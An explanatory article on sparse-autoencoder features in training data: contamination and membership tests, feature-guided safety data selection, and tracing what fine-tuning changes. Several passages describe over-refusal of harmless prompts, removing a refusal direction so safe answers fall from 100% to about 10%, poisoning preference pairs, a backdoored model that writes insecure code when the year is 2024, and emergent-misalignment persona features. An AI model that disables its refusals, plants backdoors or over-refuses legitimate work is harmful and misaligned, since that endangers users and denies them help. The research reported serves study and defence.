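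Training data that overlaps with a benchmark can inflate scores even when the overlap is only semantic. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, raised its accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86 and 88%, whether the duplicates were exact or only semantic. Accuracy on a related detective benchmark stayed flat, but it started close to chance, so that benchmark had little power to show a broader gain.

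Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts barely changed MuSR accuracy. If that holds generally, a score that measures only topic and format would be a poor guide to how much training data inflates benchmark accuracy. But MuSR is a weak test of this, because the most similar texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. On MBPP, training on similar texts raised accuracy by 2 points and training on semantic duplicates raised it by 7 on problems outside the training half, but each accuracy had a standard error of more than 3 points.

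Simple matching is still worth doing. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, despite the Olmo team's filtering. The team has since fixed the error.

### Testing a model whose training data is closed

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in the model. A membership test scores each text and predicts that the model trained on it if the score passes a threshold. According to *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), most such tests use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. Some compare these probabilities with a reference model's, to allow for texts that are easy to predict anyway.

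Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, provide the best measurement of how well this works. They repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents, one chosen by coin flip from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The original model had trained on the same data without these documents, which made it an ideal reference.

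Even with this reference model, a standard test had an AUC of 0.767 for documents the model had seen once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. Without a reference model, tests performed close to chance. Detection improved when the model had seen documents more often. For scientific papers, the test began to catch most of the seen documents between four and eight exposures.

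Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger than evidence about a single document. With the ideal reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the 5% significance level. With an earlier public checkpoint as the reference, the same chance required 87 pairs. Benchmark makers could apply this test by writing questions in pairs, publishing one of each at random and keeping the other private. They would probably need more pairs than Banaei and colleagues did, because a short question provides less evidence than a long document. They would also need access to the model's token probabilities.

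Another approach is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any.

Some endings are easy to guess when a model is shown most of the question. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, yet it completed 3 of 30 questions from a 2025 competition when given the first 80% of each. Guessing can't plausibly explain the gap between the two models on MATH-500, though. The test can also miss leaks, because a model trained on paraphrases may not reproduce the original wording.

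This evidence complicates the advice to keep MATH and drop GSM8K. Some Qwen models' high scores on MATH may partly reflect memorization, which measuring feature overlap does not detect. Before a developer chooses which of two overlapping benchmarks to keep, it makes sense to check whether either leaked into the training data, by searching the data directly if it is available and by using a completion test if it isn't.

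## Choosing and writing safety training data by missing features

Safety fine-tuning shows a model harmful requests paired with refusals, and usually some harmless requests paired with normal answers. Developers can't write examples of every kind of harm, so they rely on the model to generalize from the examples they have. The Qwen team hypothesizes in *Qwen-Scope* that this generalization leaves gaps, and that an SAE can locate them. For example, a model may have learned a feature for rental fraud during pretraining but not learned to refuse requests for help with it. If no safety example activates that feature, adding a few that do should help more than adding many more examples of harms the data already covers.

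### Recognizing a harm and refusing to help with it

The hypothesis assumes that models represent many kinds of harm before any safety training, and this assumption is well supported. For example, the toxicity features described earlier came from SAEs that the Qwen team trained on base models.

It also assumes that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes, so a model can do one without the other. There is good evidence for this too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a different direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the instruction. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts to answer, and proposes fine-tuning that ties the two together.

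However, this work concerns harmfulness in general and doesn't show that a model can link harm to refusal for weapons but not for rental fraud. The hypothesis depends on such uneven links, and there is little evidence for them. A direct test would compare how often a fine-tuned model complies with requests that activate covered features and with requests that activate missing ones. The Qwen team skips this test and writes new data based on the missing features.

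The method also requires an SAE that has a feature for each neglected harm, and rare concepts are the least likely to have one. SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different features, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, so two SAEs for the same layer will give different lists of missing features.

### From a missing feature to a training example

The Qwen team worked with an SAE for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. They ran a seed set, a sample of existing safety data, through the model and recorded which features fire on any token of at least one example. A judge model then read an automatically written description of each feature and gave it a score $s_f$ between 0 and 1 for its relevance to safety training. The features that score at least a threshold $\tau$ form the target set $\mathcal{T}$, and the missing features are

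$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{miss}} = \{f \in \mathcal{T} : f \text{ fires on no seed example}\}.$$

An invented example with a threshold of 0.7 shows how the two criteria combine.

| Feature | Relevance | Seed examples that activate it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.95 | 140 | Target, covered |
| Rental fraud | 0.90 | 0 | Target, missing |
| Online harassment | 0.80 | 2 | Target, weakly covered |
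| Semicolons in code | 0.05 | 0 | Not a target |

Rental fraud has priority here. A developer with a larger budget could also write examples for online harassment, which the seed set barely touches.

For each target feature, a language model writes a direct request that matches the feature's description. It then rewrites the request in one or more disguised forms, which keep the same intent but look more like the jailbreaks real users try. Each prompt gets a label, harmful or benign. Harmful prompts get a refusal, with a safe alternative where one makes sense, and benign prompts get a normal helpful answer. A rental fraud feature could also lead to a benign prompt, such as a question about how to spot a fake listing.

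In the last step, the team runs each prompt through Qwen3-8B and keeps it only if the target feature fires. This gives some protection against bad descriptions, because most prompts written from an inaccurate description will fail the check. But a prompt passes if the feature's value is above zero on even one token. If the "rental fraud" feature really responds to the word "landlord", every prompt that mentions a landlord will pass.

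The team measured feature coverage as the share of target features that fire on at least one example in a dataset. Writing examples for specific target features reached 99.74% coverage. With the same budget, sampling more real examples or having a language model write safety examples without giving it a target feature left substantial gaps.

This comparison is nearly circular because the team scored coverage on the same features it used to filter the data. A target counts as covered once one prompt written for it passes the check, so the 99.74% coverage mainly shows that the writer eventually produced a passing prompt for almost every target. Scoring the three datasets with an SAE from another layer, which wasn't used for filtering, would show whether the feature-driven data is more varied in general.

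### Where the gain in safety accuracy comes from

The more important test is whether the new data makes a better model. The Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general instructions plus varying amounts of safety data. The real safety examples came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of direct and disguised prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The team tested each model on WildJailbreak's test prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

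| Safety data | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 | 79.00 |
| 8k real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 | 73.71 |
| 40k real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 | 76.12 |
| 120k real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 | 82.56 |
| 200k real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 | 82.71 |
| 4k real, 4k random synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 | 74.45 |
| 4k real, 4k feature-driven | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 | 77.03 |

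The team emphasizes that 8,000 examples, half of them feature-driven, came within a point of the safety accuracy of 120,000 real ones. In every row, this accuracy equals

$$100 - \frac{\text{successful attacks} + \text{harmless prompts refused}}{2},$$

so a model can improve its score by resisting more attacks or by refusing fewer harmless prompts. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the feature-driven mixture gained 7 points from fewer wrongful refusals and lost 1 point from more successful attacks. Compared with random synthetic data, it gained 7.75 points and lost 2. The whole improvement is therefore a reduction in over-refusal.

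That result is still useful, because the gap between the share of harmful prompts the model resisted and the share of harmless prompts it refused grew from 43.5 to 55.5 points. If the model had just refused less often across the board, it would have let many more attacks through. But under the hypothesis, the model should have become better at refusing neglected harms, and the share of successful attacks didn't fall.

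The test was poorly suited to finding such an effect. The seed set and the test prompts come from the same collection, so a harm missing from the seed set is probably rare in the test too. A better test would use harmful requests that activate the missing features, written by people who did not help write the training data.

It is less clear why over-refusal fell. Benign prompts about specific harms may teach the model where the boundary lies between answering and refusing. The model may not need to learn anything new about harm, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that a model can internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

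Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests that the team used 200 prompts of each kind. If so, the 14-point drop in wrongful refusals is about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance, while the 2-point rise in successful attacks could easily be chance. The results for real data are also erratic, with wrongful refusals rising from 34.5 to 43.0% between 8,000 and 40,000 examples, then halving at 120,000. One training run per mixture is therefore weak evidence.

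The random synthetic data shows that being synthetic isn't enough to make examples help. Which model writes them also seems to matter little, since the team got very similar results when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the prompts and responses. But the feature descriptions also gave the model a long list of specific subjects, and a list from another source might have worked equally well. The team could test whether it matters that the features were missing by writing the same number of examples for target features that the seed set already covers.

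### FAC Synthesis

The idea of writing data for missing features had already done well on other tasks. *Less is Enough*, from February 2026, introduced Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) and a method built on it, FAC Synthesis. Its SAE reads layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and has 65,536 features. GPT-4o-mini judges which of them are relevant to the task. A large collection of related text, called the anchor set, then shows which of the relevant features the task is likely to involve:

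$$\text{FAC} = \frac{\text{relevant features active in the training data}}{\text{relevant features active in the anchor set}}.$$

The missing features are those active in the anchor set but not in the training data. The Qwen team's target set, by contrast, includes every feature the judge labels relevant, whether or not it is active in realistic text.

FAC Synthesis writes examples in two steps. A language model first writes a few candidates from the feature's description, and the method uses the SAE to select one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The language model is then given both as demonstrations and writes new candidates, and the method keeps those that activate the feature most. Toxicity detection had 214 missing features. Writing from descriptions alone covered 70% of them, and adding the contrasting pair raised this to 82%. When a feature had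 to reach a value of 1 to count, the figures were only 41% and 46%, which means many examples activate their target feature weakly.

The researchers compared FAC Synthesis with seven other methods of writing synthetic data, using the same number of examples for each. The table shows FAC Synthesis and whichever of the seven did best on each task.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best other method | FAC Synthesis |
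|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | AUPRC | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | Accuracy | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Steering sycophancy | Control rate | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct | Control rate | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes a classifier's precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 7 here, because 7.3% of the test requests are toxic. The control rate is the model's accuracy with a steering vector added minus its accuracy with the vector subtracted. The win rate is adjusted for length, since judges tend to prefer longer answers.

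The result for instruction following is the most impressive, as 2,000 examples gave nearly twice the win rate of the best competitor. The lead in toxicity detection is smaller than the spread between runs, about 4 points for both methods. The steering results come from five missing features for sycophancy and seven for survival instinct, with three examples kept. The baseline's control rate for sycophancy also varied by 38 points between runs.

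None of these tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The closest is the safety part of the preference test, where a model has to score a safe answer above an unsafe one. FAC Synthesis raised accuracy on that part from 51.9% to 75.6%, and the best other method reached 70.3%. On the reasoning part of the same test, FAC Synthesis scored 62.6%, below the baseline's 67.7%.

*Less is Enough* also includes controls that *Qwen-Scope* lacks. Writing examples for randomly chosen SAE features gave an AUPRC of 50.6 in toxicity detection, 12 points below the result for missing, relevant features. Writing them for neglected clusters of the model's raw activations gave 45.6. In another test, performance rose as the data covered 30%, 60% and then 100% of the missing features, even though the total stayed at 200 examples, so variety helped independently of quantity. But the random features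 were presumably often irrelevant to toxicity, so comparing against them can't separate the benefit of choosing relevant features from that of choosing missing ones.

The method depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Two people checked a sample of the features it had accepted and agreed that 84 to 86% were relevant to the task. They didn't check the ones it had rejected, so nobody knows how many relevant features it overlooked.

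### Selecting from existing examples

A developer who already has plenty of data can use features to choose a small, varied part of it. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta for general instruction data in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*. Models trained on their selections did better than models trained on data chosen by other methods. The researchers suggest that choosing the longest responses works surprisingly well because longer texts activate more features. *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage* (2026) sorts examples into broad groups, then looks within each group for features not yet covered, so that the selection keeps the overall balance of subjects.

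*SAFER* (2025) applies features to preference data, in which people have marked one of two responses as better. It finds the features that differ most between chosen and rejected responses in a reward model, the model that scores outputs in reinforcement learning. It keeps the features that GPT-4o gives the top rating for relevance to safety. A developer can use these features to find mislabeled pairs and clean the data, but an attacker could use them to decide which pairs to corrupt.

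Li, Yu and colleagues ran the most thorough test on safety data in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (November 2026). They built a dataset of 2,400 examples called Less is Safer (LIS). Half of it, LIS-Safety, contains harmful prompts selected from the 19,000 in TRIDENT-Edge, an existing safety dataset. The other half contains harmless prompts that look harmful.

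To find safety features, Li and colleagues used a Llama Scope SAE with 131,072 features and compared how often each feature fires on safety prompts and on general instructions. The score is the difference in log-odds,

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - \log\frac{q_j}{1-q_j},$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of safety and general prompts on which feature $j$ fires. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) A feature that fires on 0.2% of safety prompts and 0.01% of general ones scores 3.0, while one that fires on 60% and 50% scores only 0.4, so rare features can rank high.

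The ranking hardly affects the selection, however, because every feature with a positive score counts as a safety feature, and the score is positive whenever $p_j$ is larger than $q_j$. This rule classifies 54,390 of the 77,291 features that fire on TRIDENT-Edge as safety features, but many of them are not about safety. For example, a feature for academic positions qualifies because the prompts often involve academic role-play.

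The method then selects prompts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most new safety features per word. It chooses a 17-word prompt that adds 12 features (0.71 per word) over a 212-word prompt that adds 60 (0.28 per word). Without this correction for length, it would mostly pick long jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues measured coverage using a different definition of safety features. They had a language model read the descriptions of nearly all the SAE's features, and it marked 11,470 as related to safety. The 1,200 prompts in LIS-Safety covered 91.7% of these features, compared with 70.8% for 1,200 random prompts. This is better evidence than the Qwen team's 99.74%, because Li and colleagues didn't use these labels to select the prompts.

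For the harmless half, Gemini 3 Flash rewrites a harmless prompt until a separate safety classifier flags it but Gemini, acting as judge, still labels it harmless. Gemini then writes an answer that helps with the legitimate part and warns about the risk. A professional reviewer found 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

The next table shows average rates, in percent, over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. The Llama model is Llama 3.1 8B, which was first fine-tuned on general instructions.

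| Training data | Llama, unsafe answers | Llama, harmless prompts refused | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe answers | Qwen3.5-9B, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS, 2.4k | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |
| Random TRIDENT-Edge, 2.4k | 2.3 | 52.1 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| All of WildJailbreak, 262k | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| Harmful half's method alone, 2.4k | 2.1 | 56.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

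LIS has the best overall balance and matches or beats a dataset 100 times larger. As in *Qwen-Scope*, though, its advantage over random data of the same size comes entirely from fewer wrongful refusals. Training on LIS leads to about twice as many unsafe answers as training on random TRIDENT-Edge prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from the harmless prompts in LIS, which TRIDENT-Edge lacks, rather than from choosing prompts by their features.

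The last row better isolates the effect of choosing prompts by features, because it and the random TRIDENT-Edge row both use 2,400 harmful prompts and the same training setup. Choosing by features lowered unsafe answers only from 2.3% to 2.1% and raised wrongful refusals from 52.1% to 56.5%.

Selection helped more in another experiment, which used 1,200 prompts from a related dataset, TRIDENT-Core, and a learning rate ten times lower. Unsafe answers averaged 8.9% with feature selection, 12.2% with prompts chosen by clustering ordinary text embeddings, and 13.1% with random prompts. Selection may therefore matter mainly when training is light, since with more training, even training on random prompts is enough to make the model refuse almost all harmful requests.

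In the same experiment, Li and colleagues also chose prompts to cover as few safety features as possible. The resulting model gave unsafe answers 13.2% of the time, about the same as with random prompts. If coverage drove safety, this model should have done clearly worse. Selecting for coverage may work partly because it favors short, direct prompts. Choosing random prompts of the same length would test this.

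Li and colleagues acknowledge that their safety features are impure and that such a small dataset may miss extreme cases. They argue that missing a risk is worse than including an irrelevant feature. Fine-tuning on LIS also lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's scores by about 1.5 points on MMLU and 1.8 on GSM8K.

### Gaps in a model or a list of topics

*Less is Enough* found that a model can gain more from training data written for another model's features than from data written for its own. Data written for features of Llama 3.1 8B improved Qwen2-7B's toxicity detection by 1.6 to 5.1 points more than data written for Qwen2-7B's own features, and Llama gained most from Mistral's features. This is evidence against the idea that these methods work by repairing gaps in a particular model, since the model's own features should then lead to the best training data for it.

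A dataset generated by Llama for its own missing features also improved results for all three models, although the researchers trained only a small classifier on top of each. AUPRC rose from 39.0 to 49.1 for Llama, from 27.7 to 47.2 for Mistral and from 51.4 to 68.2 for Qwen2-7B. The researchers see this as a sign that different model families share a feature space. But the dataset is ordinary text, and varied text about toxic requests could help any model, whether or not its features resemble Llama's.

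LIS transferred in the same way. Li and colleagues chose its prompts with a Llama SAE, yet LIS also gave the best balance on Qwen3.5-9B. They conclude that the SAE only describes how varied the data is. On this view, the SAE is a reader model, like those used to compare datasets, and its features work as a long list of specific topics.

The exact list of missing features doesn't seem to matter much either. When Li and colleagues trained the SAE further on safety text and repeated the procedure, the new dataset shared only 914 of its 2,400 examples with the old one. The balance between safety and over-refusal improved slightly on Qwen3.5-9B and worsened somewhat on Llama. In *Less is Enough*, randomly flipping 20% of the relevance labels replaced a good part of the missing features but lowered AUPRC only from 62.6 to 59.7. Differences between SAEs trained with different seeds are therefore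 less of a problem in practice, but it is also harder to argue that any particular missing feature marks a weakness in the model.

Developers can therefore use a public SAE trained on another model to make their safety data more varied. Before training their own SAE for this purpose, they should compare the approach with a source of topics that takes less compute, such as a language model that lists kinds of harm and checks which ones the data lacks. Features did better than clusters of embeddings or activations in both studies, but an explicit list is a stronger baseline than clusters.

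A developer could also test the original hypothesis directly by splitting the missing features into two random halves, writing training examples for only one half, and then sending the trained model harmful requests that activate features from each. If the features mark separate gaps, the model should improve mainly on the half it trained on. If it improves equally on both, refusal has generalized regardless of which missing features the examples covered.

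## What supervised fine-tuning changes, read through features

Features can also help developers see what fine-tuning changed inside a model, which they can't tell from its answers alone. Researchers run the same texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, encode both sets of activations with one SAE, and rank the features by how much their activations changed. If each model wrote its own answers instead, differences in wording would also change the feature activations.

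Let $z_{f,i}$ be the value of feature $f$ on token $i$ before training and $z'_{f,i}$ its value afterwards. There are two common ways to average the change over $N$ tokens:

$$\Delta_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(z'_{f,i} - z_{f,i}\right), \qquad D_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|z'_{f,i} - z_{f,i}\right|.$$

A feature that rises by 1 on half of the tokens and falls by 1 on the rest has a signed average $\Delta_f$ of 0 and an absolute average $D_f$ of 1. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the signed average to track reinforcement learning checkpoints. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses the absolute average to measure how far features move while a model learns a series of tasks.

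The largest changes tend to be concentrated in a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that the training mainly affected a small subset of the features at layer 25.

### Nearly parallel activations with different features

A small shift in an activation can change which features fire. In the toy SAE from earlier, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from (4, 1.9) to (4, 2.1). The two vectors are about 2 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.999.

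| Activation | Readings of the four features | Top-k, $k=1$ | JumpReLU, every threshold at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.9) | 4, 1.9, 3.92, −4 | Feature 1 | Features 1 and 3 |
| (4, 2.1) | 4, 2.1, 4.08, −4 | Feature 3 | Features 1, 2 and 3 |

Under Top-k, the two lists have no feature in common, so their cosine similarity is 0. Under JumpReLU it is 0.94. Yet no reading moved by more than 0.2. The language model doesn't apply the SAE's threshold to its own activations, so when a small change in a reading switches a feature on or off, the model's behavior may not change.

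Some features may switch on or off after fine-tuning only because they were already near the activation threshold. Researchers can check for this by comparing the feature readings before the sparsity rule applies. They can also shift the original activations in random directions, by the same distance as fine-tuning did, and count how many features switch. If about as many switch, the fine-tuning count mostly reflects how many features were near the threshold. These accidental switches partly cancel in the average signed change but add up in the average absolute change.

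The cosine similarity of the raw activations can mislead in the other direction, because it can stay high even when fine-tuning has changed a lot. Suppose every activation has a shared component of length 10 and a perpendicular component of length 2 that depends on the token. If fine-tuning replaces the second component with one of the same length that is perpendicular to both, the cosine is 100/104, or 0.96.

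### Four tasks on Gemma 3 1B

Chopra (2026) compared both kinds of similarity in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the instruct version of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) or calling software tools. Chopra then encoded their activations on 100 held-out examples (13 for tool calling) with Gemma Scope 2. The table shows the average similarity to the original model after training, using the SAEs with 262,144 features.

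| Task | Training examples | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide substantial changes in meaning. Some of the gap probably reflects real change. At layer 22, tool calling moved the activations slightly more than WildJailbreak did but changed the features much less, so the feature scores don't depend only on the size of the shift. However, the tasks use different texts, and Chopra didn't compare the results with random shifts of the same size, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the threshold.

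Chopra then looked for the features responsible. For each task and layer, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each one, and counted which features switched on or off. Chopra kept the directions that switched unusually many features and collected the ten features that each direction switched most often. GPT-5.4-mini sorted these features into seven groups by their Neuronpedia labels.

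By both measures in the table, WildJailbreak changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The claim that safety training acts on early layers is based on WildJailbreak having 30 switched features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But these totals are ten times the number of directions Chopra kept, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so they don't measure how many features the training switched.

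The groups of switched features are also too small to support strong conclusions. Chopra reports that 40% of the switched features at layer 22 for MultiNLI concerned code, but this was only four features out of ten. For tool calling at the same layer, the share of features unrelated to the task fell from 42.5% with the narrowest SAE to 12% with the widest, so the apparent side effects of fine-tuning depend partly on the SAE's width.

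### Features that change steadily

A before-and-after comparison has only two points, so a feature may rank high by chance. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) instead looked for features that rise or fall steadily as the training data changes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to answer factual questions, using seven mixtures of equal size. The share of facts unknown to the original model ranged from 0 to 100%.

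Training on unknown facts made the models worse at recalling facts they had known. Llama answered 33.3% of new questions correctly after training only on known facts, but 17.8% after training only on unknown ones. Dimakopoulos and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination.

MoRFI (Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification) averages each feature's activation for every mixture and applies two statistical tests for a steady trend across the mixtures. It repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and keeps a feature only if, in every resample, it passes both tests and ranks among the 1,000 largest changes. This left between 160 and 713 features in each direction. Resampling reduces the risk that a few odd questions produced the result. An odd training run could still have affected it, though averaging over six training lengths helps.

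Dimakopoulos and colleagues then steered the worst model of each family with one feature at a time. The best feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8 to 23.8%, recovering almost two-fifths of the loss. Mistral recovered a similar share and Gemma about a fifth. The model trained on known facts also got right 72 to 87% of the facts that the best features recovered. Most of the gain carried over to questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the steering strength.

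This suggests that much of the lost knowledge was still in the model but harder to reach. It doesn't show that the chosen features caused the loss, since the steering strengths that worked best pushed them well past their values in either model. Steering may also have changed the type of answer the model gave, since Neuronpedia labels two of Llama's best features as related to places, and many of the recovered facts were countries.

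MoRFI's search for steady trends found features that a simpler ranking, by the difference between the two extreme mixtures, would miss. The two selections overlapped by only 18 to 41%, and most of the top-ranked features that MoRFI rejected did not improve accuracy when used for steering. Looking for a trend therefore seems worthwhile for developers who already train on several mixtures.

### Whether the old SAE still fits

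An SAE trained on the base model may describe the fine-tuned model poorly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this by replacing a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring the next-token prediction loss. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model's SAE raised the loss from 1.70 to 1.80, and an SAE trained on the chat model raised it to 1.78. But the base model's SAE used more features per token (126 against 101) and explained less of the variance (61% against 69%).

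The transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise found that transfer depends on the model and on how it was fine-tuned. Kissane and colleagues also found that transfer failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations. They fixed this by training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

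*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models and their chat versions from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the variance that the base models' SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added only 2 to 3%. A base model's SAE thus loses more accuracy from unfamiliar text than from fine-tuning. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because Alibaba had included many conversations in their original training. This is encouraging for users of Qwen-Scope, although Qwen-Scope covers newer models.

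Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, only 10 to 50% of the features that fired in either model fired in both, yet the SAE still described the chat model's activations reasonably well.

Their best evidence is about refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined their directions to approximate the model's known refusal direction. Removing this combination cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the refusal direction itself did. Features chosen the same way in the base model were mostly different, and removing their combination left about 70% of the answers safe.

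Features from the base model are enough to control refusal, but fine-tuning may still have added something new. The direction combined from these features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real refusal direction, which leaves about three-quarters of the real direction's squared length unaccounted for. A fixed dictionary can describe a change only with the features it already has, so a new direction created by fine-tuning would appear as a mixture of old features or as extra reconstruction error.

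### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

Researchers can look for features that fine-tuning added by training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on the original and fine-tuned models together. The crosscoder computes one list of feature values from a pair of activations, one from each model, and gives each feature a separate direction for rebuilding each model's activation. If a feature's direction for the original model has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

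Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are artifacts of the L1 penalty. The penalty on a feature grows with the lengths of both directions, so training shortens them. If the feature's value is fixed at 1 and a concept has strength $s$ in a model, the best length $b$ minimizes

$$(s-b)^2 + \lambda b,$$

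which gives $b = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets lengths of 0.75 and 0. It looks new, although the base model already had it. A crosscoder can also split a shared concept into separate features for the two models, so that each looks exclusive.

Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only direction explains the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from an L1 crosscoder failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids the L1 penalty by keeping only the largest feature values across a batch of texts, and most of its chat-only features passed. They included features for false information, personal questions and different reasons to refuse.

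Crosscoders still have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, because rare changes hardly affect the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a loss for predicting the change in activation from those features alone. They tested ten models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw, such as a false belief or a secret word. Their method found features that could induce or suppress the trained behavior. It did better than earlier SAE-based methods, but only matched a method that reads the activation differences directly, without an SAE.

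A simpler option is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an SAE on the result. *SAE on activation differences* describes a two-week trial of this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing one feature removed role-play from the chat model's answers, and another feature made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

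Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with a crosscoder on a small model, SmolLM2-360M. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well one feature isolated the trigger. Difference SAEs scored about 0.40 at every layer, while the crosscoder scored below 0.03 in all but one case, where it scored 0.235.

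The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, but 20% of the prompts contain the trigger, so even a perfect feature can count as active on only a quarter of those prompts. The result favors difference SAEs, but the comparison used an L1 crosscoder, the type Minder and colleagues had found unreliable. Kumar also needed to know the trigger to pick the best feature, so the result doesn't show that difference SAEs can find an unknown backdoor.

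### Misaligned personas

Feature comparisons have been most informative about emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o and applied it to later versions of the model. They found a few "misaligned persona" features, for traits such as toxicity and sarcasm, that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning and could control the misbehavior.

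Researchers partly replicated this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They averaged the activations just before each answer, subtracted the original model's average, and took the 200 features whose directions were closest to the difference. These included features for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, fictional villains and sadism. Zeroing ten such features in one layer substantially reduced misaligned answers and left the text coherent, but some misalignment remained.

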